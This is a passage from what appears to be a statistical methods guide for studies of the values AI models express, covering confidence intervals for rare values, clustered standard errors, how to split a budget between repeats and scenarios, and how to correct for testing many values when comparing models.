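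For a rare value, the standard error is about the frequency divided by √*k*, where *k* is the number of cases. With 31 cases, the standard error is 18% of the frequency. "Helpfulness" has about 72,000 cases, and its standard error is a third of one percent of its frequency.

Rounding can add as much uncertainty as sampling. A frequency that rounds to 0.01% could stand for 16 to 46 conversations in this sample. Studies should therefore publish the counts for rare values so that readers can calculate their own intervals. Labelling errors can be even larger at such low frequencies, as the previous section explained.

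The uniform prior also calls for caution when a value is rare. It shifts the average of the updated distribution as if the sample had two more conversations, one with the value and one without. This makes almost no difference for a value with 72,000 cases, but it doubles the estimate for a value with one case. Wilson and exact intervals don't require justifying a prior for each rare value.

If a study computes a separate 95% interval for each of 3,307 values, about 165 of the intervals will not contain the true frequency, even if every assumption holds. Nobody can tell which intervals those are.

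### A value that never appears

When a value appears in none of *n* conversations, its true frequency may still be above zero. If the true frequency is *p*, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the highest frequency that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a value appears in none of 300 conversations, the upper limit is 1%. For 308,210 conversations, it is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The limits for 0 of 80 in the table are a little higher than 3/80 (3.75%) because two-sided intervals allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

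The rule does not apply directly to a value missing from the published list of 3,307, because Anthropic's privacy software may have deleted a few cases of it. If the software removed values with up to five cases, the upper limit would be about 10.5/*n*, or 0.0034%.

Methods that measure uncertainty from the spread of the data fail when a value never appears in the sample. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws observations from the sample, can give an interval from zero to zero when every observation is zero. If a value appears in none of 300 conversations, it will appear in none of the redrawn samples either.

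### When observations are not independent

All the methods so far assume that conversations are independent. Two conversations with the same user may not be, because people return with similar requests and phrase them similarly. Repeated runs of one scenario are even more alike. If a model recommends caution in its first nine answers to a scenario, the tenth adds very little to what the researcher knows about other scenarios.

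The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, where a group is a scenario with all its repeats or a user with all their conversations. It also equals the correlation between two observations from the same group. Observations from the same group are no more alike than observations from different groups when ρ = 0, and are identical when ρ = 1.

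Suppose each group has *m* observations with variance σ². The variance of their average contains *m* terms of size σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by *m*². This simplifies to

σ²/*m* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent observations. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same variance.

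For example, if a study has 500 scenarios with 10 repeats of each, a frequency of 20% and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6, or 6.4. The 5,000 answers therefore give about as much information as 780 independent ones. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.57 points, and multiplying it by √6.4 corrects it to 1.43 points. The 95% interval is then about 17% to 23%, wider than the 19% to 21% from the simple formula.

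Researchers can estimate ρ from as few as two repeats per scenario. If the two disagree in a share *d* of scenarios, *d*/2 is the average variance within scenarios, and

ρ = 1 − *d* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

If the frequency is 20% and runs disagree in 12.8% of scenarios, ρ is 1 − 0.128/0.32, or 0.6. Each value needs its own estimate of ρ, since a model may express honesty at much the same rate in every scenario but humility only in certain ones.

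The standard error of 1.43 points applies to a claim about scenarios in general. For a claim about only these 500 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, so only the variance between repeats counts. That variance is 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064, which gives a standard error of √(0.064/5,000), or 0.36 points. The simple formula's 0.57 points is correct for neither claim. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on coding problems, makes the same objection to a Wilson interval that pools all runs.

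The rule of three is also less reliable when answers are grouped. If a value is absent from all 5,000 answers, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.06%. But if the value depends mainly on the scenario, the answers amount to only about 500 independent observations, and a limit of 0.6% is safer.

### How much dependence matters in practice

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the variability of scores on a mathematics test that creates many variants of each problem by changing names and numbers in a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained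 the true score only 51% of the time.

Value studies often build several scenarios from one template, for instance by placing different professions in the same dilemma. Each template then forms a group, and grouping by scenario instead would still make the interval too narrow. Researchers should group observations at the highest level at which they share material.

Categories whose mix stays fixed across repetitions are not groups in this sense. A repetition of Anthropic's 2026 study would use the same 20 languages in the same proportions, so the choice of languages adds no sampling error to the overall figure. Qiu showed the effect of a fixed mix with mathematics problems sorted by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of categories changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when it was fixed.

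Huang and colleagues sampled real conversations, not users, so frequent users could appear several times. The resulting dependence between conversations probably matters little for common values. Even a design effect of 4 would only widen the interval for "helpfulness" from ±0.15 to ±0.30 percentage points. For a rare value, it could matter a lot. The 31 conversations with "amorality" might come from 31 people, or from three people who each tried about ten times to provoke the model. The standard error would be about 18% of the frequency with 31 people, but nearer 60% with three.

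### Clustered standard errors

The formula for the design effect assumes groups of equal size, but some users have one conversation in a sample and others have 50. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that works with groups of any size and does not require a separate estimate of ρ:

1. Subtract the overall frequency from every observation, which is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent.
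2. Add up the results within each group.
3. Square each group's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the number of observations.

For example, a model might answer four scenarios five times each and recommend caution in 5, 4, 1 and 0 of the answers. The overall frequency is 50%, or 2.5 answers per scenario, so the four counts differ from it by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 17. The clustered standard error is therefore √17/20, or 20.6 percentage points, while the simple formula gives 11.2. Four scenarios are far too few for a reliable result, but the calculation is the same for 500.

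When every scenario has the same number of repeats, the researcher can calculate the standard error more simply. They find the value's frequency in each scenario, then divide the standard deviation of those frequencies by the square root of the number of scenarios. In the example with 500 scenarios, the standard deviation is 32 points, which again gives a standard error of 32/√500 = 1.43 points.

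Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.46. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. A survey that asks a model 63 questions in 11 languages has the same structure as MGSM, so its 693 answers are not independent.

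Simulations in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) support the correction. They used samples of 10,000 observations in groups of about 3 to 100. Intervals that ignored the groups covered the true value less than 95% of the time, while those with clustered standard errors reached 95%.

Adjusting for clustering does not fix the simple formula's problems near 0% and 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) reports simulations with about three texts per person. The simple 95% interval contained the true value too rarely, even after an adjustment for ρ. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time when the calculation used the effective sample size and also allowed for the limited number of people. For a frequency of 20% and an effective sample size of 780, the Wilson formula gives a 95%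 interval of 17.3% to 22.9%.

### Resampling whole scenarios or users

The cluster bootstrap measures uncertainty by simulating new studies from the data. For 500 scenarios, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 scenarios at random from the 500 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn scenario together, and calculate the value's frequency.
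3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 frequencies. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

When conversations are grouped by user, the computer draws users and keeps all of each user's conversations. The common mistake is to draw individual answers or conversations instead, which breaks up the groups and gives an interval as narrow as the simple interval.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* adds a second stage that redraws the repeats within each chosen scenario. In simulations with 99 problems and five runs of each, the resulting intervals contained the true average between 94.9% and 95.6% of the time.

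Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since a formula gives the same answer. It is more useful when calculating a frequency takes several steps. For example, if researchers correct a frequency for labelling errors, they can resample the human-labelled conversations along with the main data and repeat the correction each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both.

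Both the bootstrap and clustered standard errors need many groups. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a set of programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one. With a single group, every redrawn study consists of the same group, so the bootstrap cannot measure how much groups differ.

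This limit also applies to time. If a claim covers a year of Claude.ai but the sample comes from one week, the sample contains only one group and can't show how much the frequency varies from week to week.

Researchers with few groups can use an estimate of ρ from other data. Qiu estimated it from a pilot on 15 other source questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage with 10 templates to 93%. However, ρ depends on the model as well as the test, so an estimate from one model may not apply to another.

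Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model that gives each group its own frequency, assumes that these frequencies are spread around an overall one, and estimates the overall frequency and the spread together. Of the methods they compared on simulated grouped data, including clustered standard errors, only this one reached the intended coverage at every sample size. As in their simpler simulation, the data came from the same model that the method assumes, so the method may do worse on real data.

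### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on how many times the value appears and whether the observations fall into groups. If a study corrects for labelling errors, the interval in every row of the table must include that correction.

| Data | Method |
|---|---|
| Thousands of independent conversations, with a value that is neither rare nor almost universal | Wilson or the simple formula, which give nearly the same result |
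| A few hundred independent conversations or fewer, or a frequency near 0% or 100% | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| Independent conversations and a claim that needs at least 95% coverage | Exact |
| A rare value in a large sample of independent conversations | Wilson or exact, published with the count |
| A value that never appears | An upper limit of 3/*n*, with *n* the number of scenarios or users if observations are grouped |
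| The same number of repeats for every scenario | Standard deviation of the scenario frequencies, divided by the square root of the number of scenarios |
| Different numbers of conversations per user | Clustered standard error, or Wilson with the effective sample size if the frequency is near 0% or 100% |
| A frequency that results from several steps of calculation | Bootstrap that redraws whole scenarios or users |
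| About 20 groups or fewer | A design effect with ρ from a pilot or earlier study, or a Bayesian model with groups |

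## Choosing how many repeats and how many scenarios

A simulation study can use its budget to add scenarios or to collect more answers to the ones it has. Repeats reduce only the uncertainty from variation among answers to the same scenario, while new scenarios also reduce the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. If a claim extends beyond the scenarios in the study, repeats can therefore remove only part of its error.

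### The two parts of the variance

Suppose a study gives a model each of *n* scenarios *k* times, and the model expresses a given value with probability *p*ᵢ each time it answers scenario *i*. The measured frequency could have been different if the researchers had drawn other scenarios, with other probabilities, or if the model had answered the same scenarios differently.

The between-scenario variance, *B*, is the variance of *p*ᵢ across scenarios. A single answer to scenario *i* has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the within-scenario variance, *W*, is the average of this quantity over all scenarios. Averaging *k* independent repeats divides *W* by *k*, so the measured frequencies of individual scenarios have a variance of *B* + *W*/*k*. Averaging over *n* independent scenarios then divides everything by *n*:

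variance of the overall frequency = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

The number of repeats divides only *W*. More repeats give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to the scenarios in the study, but no information about the scenarios that the study left out.

The previous section's example has 500 scenarios, a frequency of 20% and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, so *B* is 0.096 and *W* is 0.064. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

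| Repeats | Answers | Claim about scenarios in general | Claim about these 500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1.53 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.39 | 0 |

For a claim about scenarios in general, collecting ten times as many answers on the same 500 scenarios reduces the error by only a fifth. Using 5,000 different scenarios with one answer each would reduce it to 0.57 points. Even 1,000 scenarios with one answer each give a smaller error (1.26 points) than 500 scenarios with any number of repeats.

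In the last column, *B*/*n* drops out, so the error shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats.

### The most that repeats can achieve

Unlimited repeats reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + *W*/*B* compared with one answer per scenario. In the example this factor is 1.67, so repeats can narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured the ceiling on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem at temperature 0.3. Across 14 models, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14%. The ceiling is low because, on about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five, which leaves little variance within problems.

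A model that expresses a value in about half its answers to most scenarios would have a much higher ceiling. Miller works through a case where the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes *B* 1/12, *W* 1/6 and the ceiling 3. Two repeats then remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) had more recent models analyse simulated financial data and decide whether returns were predictable. Each model analysed 40 data sets three times. Variation between reruns made up 26% of the variance of a single decision for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra, which implies ceilings of about 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9. Liu calls the analysis exploratory, and like the programming study, it doesn't concern values. But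 it shows that repeats can help more when a task is long and involves many intermediate choices, even with strong models.

When the answer is a single token, as in some surveys, researchers can reach the ceiling without repeats by using the model's probability for each option in place of a sampled answer. This removes *W*. Setting the temperature to zero also removes *W*, but Miller warns against using it for this purpose. In his evenly spread case, *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as for a single answer at the normal temperature, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

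### When the scenarios are fixed

A company that runs the same test suite on every release may care only about those scenarios. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, studied this situation with models of that time and two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 questions and one of 5,760. They ran the sets up to 30 times and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the average of a later set of runs should fall:

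average ± *t* × *s* × √(1/*k* + 1/*k*′)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores from *k* whole runs, *k*′ is the number of runs in the later study, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when *k* is small (4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten). A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval because it allows for chance variation in both studies. Every run uses the same questions, so *s* does not include variance between questions.

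Blackwell and colleagues wanted an interval less than one percentage point wide in total, and with temperature zero and a fixed seed they rarely needed more than three repeats to get it. That rule depends on how consistently their models answered questions about directions. In the example with 500 scenarios, three repeats would typically give a prediction interval about 8 points wide, and getting below one point would take about 42 repeats. Their preference for temperature zero also has a drawback, because that setting and the fixed seed together raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large set from 55% to 59%, a shift four times the width they were aiming for.

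If the later study draws new scenarios, variance between scenarios again adds to the uncertainty. With 500 new scenarios and one answer to each, the second frequency would fall within about 5 percentage points of the first in 95% of cases.

### Estimating both variances in a pilot

Researchers do not know *B* and *W* in advance, but a pilot with 100 scenarios and five repeats of each gives usable estimates. The pilot should use the same source of scenarios and the same temperature as the main study. The table shows an invented pilot with a frequency of 20%.

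| Answers expressing the value | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 64 |
| 1 of 5 | 12 |
| 2 of 5 | 7 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 9 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Calculate each scenario's frequency *f*ᵢ and then *k*/(*k* − 1) × *f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ). The average over all scenarios estimates *W*. The factor *k*/(*k* − 1), here 5/4, is needed because a handful of repeats varies less around its own average than around the true chance. The 17 scenarios with one or four positive answers contribute 0.2 each, and the ten with two or three contribute 0.3 each. The total is 6.4, so *W* is 0.064.
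2. Calculate the ordinary variance of the 100 scenario frequencies, which is 0.110.
3. Subtract *W*/*k*, or 0.013, because chance in five answers would spread the frequencies even if all scenarios were alike. This leaves 0.097 for *B*.

If the subtraction gives a negative number, *B* is close to zero and repeats are worth nearly as much as new scenarios.

The researchers can then find the number of scenarios they need by dividing *B* + *W*/*k* by the square of the standard error they want. In the example, they need about 1,540 scenarios with one answer each, or 1,045 with five answers each, for an interval of ±2 points.

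A pilot of this size is only a rough guide. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used 99 problems and five runs, and its 95% intervals for the ceiling were typically 0.33 wide, roughly the distance between the median ceiling and 1. With two runs, the width was 0.54. Estimates are worse for rare values, because a value that has a frequency of 1% and depends mainly on the scenario may appear in only one pilot scenario or in none.

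Researchers need to decide how to count refusals before the pilot starts. A model that refuses all five times looks perfectly consistent, even though its refusals don't show how it would answer. Researchers can count a refusal as an answer that doesn't express the value, or they can leave the scenario out and report how many scenarios they left out.

### Dividing a budget

Let *c*ₛ be the cost of one more scenario and *c*ᵣ the cost of one more answer, including its label. A study then costs *n*(*c*ₛ + *kc*ᵣ). Multiplying this by the variance cancels *n* and leaves

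*Bc*ₛ + *Wc*ᵣ + *kBc*ᵣ + *Wc*ₛ/*k*

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*k* = √(*c*ₛ/*c*ᵣ × *W*/*B*)

If scenarios cost nothing, it is best to collect one answer to each. Repeats become worthwhile when experts have to write and check every scenario. In the example, *W*/*B* is 0.67, so a second repeat is worthwhile once a scenario costs more than collecting three answers.

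The table shows the standard error, in points, for a budget of $1,000 if each answer costs 2 cents. It compares scenarios written by experts at $2 each with scenarios written by a model at 4 cents each.

| Repeats | Scenarios at $2 | Scenarios at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

The formula gives eight repeats for expert scenarios, but anything from five to 20 works almost as well, so researchers do not need precise cost figures. The figures for cheap scenarios assume that the scenarios are independent, which may not hold if a model writes thousands of them, because many may be variations on a few themes.

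### Testing the rules of thumb

Researchers often run everything three or five times. With *k* repeats, they remove a share 1 − 1/*k* of the variance that repeats can remove, whatever the values of *B* and *W*. Three repeats remove two thirds of it and five remove 80%, so either number is reasonable for a claim about scenarios in general. This fits the Q-sort study, where scores were hardly more stable with five repeats than with three. For a claim about a fixed set of scenarios, this reasoning doesn't justify stopping at three or five, because the error keeps falling with every repeat.

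Some testers repeat small tests more often than large ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index used ten runs of a mathematics test with 30 questions and one run of a test with over 12,000. With the variances from the example, 30 scenarios would have a standard error of 7.3 points after one run and 5.8 after ten, while 12,000 scenarios run once would have a standard error of 0.4. Ten runs would give a good measure of those 30 scenarios (a standard error of 1.5 points), but the 30 would still be a poor sample of any wider set.

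*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule directly on 105 mathematics problems, which again are not about values. Eight models answered each problem three times at temperature 0.7, in two languages and with two kinds of prompt. The models' intraclass correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.68. For a claim about new problems, that mean implies that using three runs instead of one reduces the standard error by about 11%. The study reports a 5% reduction, but it also says the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would be a 42% reduction. These statements are inconsistent, so the 5% figure is a weak basis for planning.

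In the study's better-known result, single runs put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined in 10 of 12 comparisons. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. But the combined ranking includes the runs being compared with it, so some of the agreement is built in. Three runs match it perfectly by definition, so that match is not evidence that three runs are enough.

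Three runs are also far too few to estimate a standard deviation from the overall results. Suppose they give frequencies of 19%, 20% and 21%, which have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 points. With three runs, the estimate will be less than half the true value in 22% of cases. With ten runs, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

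Counting the scenarios in which the three repeats disagree, as with the Reddit dilemmas, gives a much better estimate. In the example, the repeats should disagree in about 19% of the 500 scenarios. The resulting estimate of the standard deviation between runs, √(*W*/*n*), will usually be within about 9% of the true figure.

This calculation assumes that random variation is independent across scenarios. It leaves out anything that shifts all the answers in a run together, such as the change in GPT-4o's trolley answers between two days in March. If whole runs differ by much more than √(*W*/*n*), something changed between them, and the researcher should run the test on more days before adding repeats.

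### Adding wordings and labelling passes

Generalizability theory extends the two-part formula to more sources of variation. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends partly on the topic and the marker. Topic and marker are facets, the theory's term for such sources of variation. In a value study, the facets can be scenarios, wordings, repeats and labelling passes (readings of the same answer by the same labelling model).

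A generalizability study, or G-study, varies every facet on a small scale and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those variances to calculate the error of untried designs. The pilot above is a simple G-study, and choosing *k* from it is a D-study. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* teaches this two-stage method for choosing the number of test items and raters in AI evaluations.

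Suppose a study puts each of *n* scenarios to the model in *w* wordings, with *k* repeats of each and *l* labelling passes per answer. The variance of the overall frequency is

*S*/*n* + *V*/*w* + *I*/(*nw*) + *R*/(*nwk*) + *L*/(*nwkl*)

*S* is the variance between scenarios after averaging over wordings. *V* is the variance in overall frequency between wordings. *I* is the variance from wordings affecting some scenarios differently from others, for example by raising caution in medical scenarios and lowering it in workplace ones. *R* is the variance from repeats, and *L* is the variance from labelling passes. Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws of that kind in the study.

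A study with only one wording cannot separate *S* from *I*, and a study with only one labelling pass cannot separate *R* from *L*. The example's 0.096 might therefore be the sum of 0.080 for *S* and 0.016 for *I*, and its 0.064 might be the sum of 0.050 for *R* and 0.014 for *L*. Suppose also that the overall frequency has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings, so *V* is 0.0009. *V* is by far the smallest variance, but only additional wordings reduce its contribution. The table shows the standard errors, in points, for 500 scenarios.

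| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one answer | 500 | 3.5 |
| One wording, one answer, ten labelling passes | 500 | 3.5 |
| One wording, ten repeats | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| Ten wordings, each used for 50 scenarios, one answer | 500 | 2.0 |
| Five wordings of every scenario, two repeats | 5,000 | 1.9 |
| Ten wordings of every scenario, one answer | 5,000 | 1.6 |

Dividing ten wordings among the scenarios requires no more answers than using one, and it reduces the error more than ten repeats do. The usual formula would give an error of 1.8 points for the first design, about half the true error. This is consistent with Messing's finding, cited in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), that simple standard errors are 40% to 60% too small once wording and the judging model count as sources of error.

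The G-study has to run each wording at least twice, because otherwise chance variation in the answers looks like sensitivity to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its wording component as an upper bound for this reason. In theory it separates variance from test items, wordings and runs, but it reports only two components. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many paraphrases a test needs.

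Messing treats temperature, the tested model and the scoring method as fixed rather than as random draws from a larger set, so more data within one design will not average out their effects. The same applies to the labelling model's general strictness or leniency.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Five models answered the 80 questions of a general chat test, and the same five scored all the answers. When one model scored one answer to each question, the scoring model's leniency or strictness relative to the panel accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score. Averaging over 80 questions had made all the other components of the variance small.

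Their remedy is to rotate the scoring models so that each scores an equal share of the answers. This requires no more scoring than using one model, and the average differences between the five cancel out. With five scores per question, rotation gave 27% to 40% less variance than choosing a scoring model at random each time. It cannot remove a bias that all five share. The choice of scoring model also matters more for some qualities than for others. When *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared scores from several providers' models, differences between the texts explained 74% of the variance for sentiment, but only 34.4% on average across all the qualities it scored.

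### Decompositions of answers to value questions

Published estimates of variance components for values are scarce. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, come closest to providing them. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation of the answers over ten reruns of one prompt, and again over 30 versions of the system prompt (three tones combined with ten descriptions of the respondent). They added these two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers.

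This noise-to-signal ratio had a median of 0.87 and was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases. In those cases, a single answer varies more than the models typically differ from one another. An average over many prompts is much more stable than a single answer. If the 30 prompts were independent draws, averaging over them would make the wording error about 5.5 times smaller. They are not fully independent, because ten prompts share each tone, and changing only the tone moved one model as far as the distance between some countries on a map of cultural values.

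The ratio also differed between closely related models. Under the same procedure, its median was 0.00 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.14 for GPT-4o, so a pilot on one model does not reliably predict the ratio for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between reruns, but Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to the settings they used and treat the model's ratios as lower bounds.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used personality and value questionnaires in which three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts. Models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of 139 valid pairs, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. Close to half of the variation between models on a single item therefore came from models answering the same prompt differently when asked again.

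Both studies compare models on fixed questions, so neither provides the between-scenario variance that the planning formula needs. The Reddit dilemmas allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models, had a within-dilemma variance of at most 0.045. For a verdict given 20% of the time, the between-dilemma variance is then at least 0.115, and the repeat ceiling is at most 1.39. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, the ceiling would be at most 1.09. These ceilings apply to single verdicts. The within-scenario share of the variance could be considerably larger in an open conversation of several turns.

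## Deciding whether two models differ

When researchers compare two models, each model's frequency has its own sampling error. If the two frequencies come from different conversations, the errors are independent and their variances add:

standard error of the difference = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

If a labelling model marks caution in 20% of 1,000 conversations with one model and in 22% of 1,000 with another, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so either model could be the more cautious one.

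### Sample size and power

Researchers comparing two models can report a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when the models are the same. Power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

At the 5% level, a measured difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, 80% of measured differences lie above δ − 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to reach the threshold of 1.96, so δ must be at least 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of conversations per model gives

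*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between 20% and 22% takes 7.85 × 0.3316/0.0004, or about 6,500, conversations per model. The table gives other cases, and its last column applies to a study that tests 339 values, with a correction explained below.

| True frequencies | One value tested | 339 values tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 | 70,100 |
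| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 17,800 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 21,200 |

These numbers are for independent conversations. If some users have several conversations in the sample, the researcher has to multiply the numbers by the design effect.

Studies that are too small also exaggerate the differences they find. With 1,000 conversations per model, a difference must reach about 3.6 percentage points to be significant. If the true frequencies are 20% and 22%, about one study in five will find a significant difference, and nearly all of those studies will report a gap at least 1.8 times the true one. If only significant results are published, readers will see only the exaggerated figures.

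### Testing many values at once

If two models are identical and a researcher tests 339 values at the 5% level, about 17 values will appear to differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each difference has to exceed 3.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting that one model expresses a value in 20% of conversations and the other in 22% then requires 17,800 conversations per model.

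The number of conversations needed rises slowly beyond 339 values. Huang and colleagues tested which values go with which tasks, using a Bonferroni correction for all 3,307 values, which gave a threshold of 4.33. At that threshold, the same comparison would need about 22,000 conversations per model, a quarter more than for 339 values.

Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values (each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models were the same) from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/339, the next with 0.05/338 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

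Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study reports. To keep that rate at or below 5% across 339 tests, it finds the largest rank *i* for which the *i*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/339, and accepts every difference up to that rank. If 100 values pass, the cutoff is 0.0147, and a difference between 20% and 22% needs about 8,900 conversations per model. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Values such as warmth and rigour tend not to appear together, so a cautious researcher could use a version that is valid under any dependence, whose cutoffs are about 6.4 times smaller for 339 tests.

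Controlling the false discovery rate suits an exploratory map of how two models differ, because one wrong entry does little harm. Holm's method is safer for a headline claim about a single value. Researchers can avoid most of the loss of statistical power from correcting for many comparisons by naming a few main values before they see the data and treating the rest as exploratory.

The correction has to cover every test the researcher ran. Three models form three pairs, so testing each pair on 339 values takes 1,017 tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg method to all pairs, so users cannot correct only for the pairs they want to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ on the same questions, a sensible step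 before comparing pairs.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so readers who take overlap to mean no difference, as many do, are applying too strict a test. When both models have the same standard error, the intervals separate only if the frequencies are more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one frequency, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors is enough for significance.

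With 4,000 conversations per model, frequencies of 20% and 22% have intervals of 18.8% to 21.2% and 20.7% to 23.3%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points and excludes zero.

Checking whether one model's frequency falls outside the other's interval is too lenient, because it ignores the error in the first frequency. If the models are the same, this check will find a difference about 17% of the time. The comparison should use the interval for the difference between the two frequencies.

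### Giving both models the same scenarios

In a simulation, both models can answer the same scenarios. Almost any model might urge caution to someone quitting a job without savings, but hardly any would to someone choosing a film. If each model gets its own scenarios, one may by chance get more of the risky ones. When both get the same set, the mix of scenarios still affects how often each model urges caution, but that effect largely cancels out of the difference between them.

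Let *p*₁ᵢ and *p*₂ᵢ be the chances that the two models express a value in scenario *i*, and let *D* be the variance of *p*₁ᵢ − *p*₂ᵢ across scenarios. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' between-scenario variances, then

*D* = *B*₁ + *B*₂ − 2 × covariance of *p*₁ᵢ and *p*₂ᵢ

The more the models agree on which scenarios call for the value, the larger the covariance and the smaller *D*. The random variation in the answers is independent between models, so pairing does not reduce it. With *k* answers per scenario from each model, it adds *W*₁/*k* + *W*₂/*k*. Averaging over *n* scenarios gives

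variance of the difference = (*D* + *W*₁/*k* + *W*₂/*k*)/*n*

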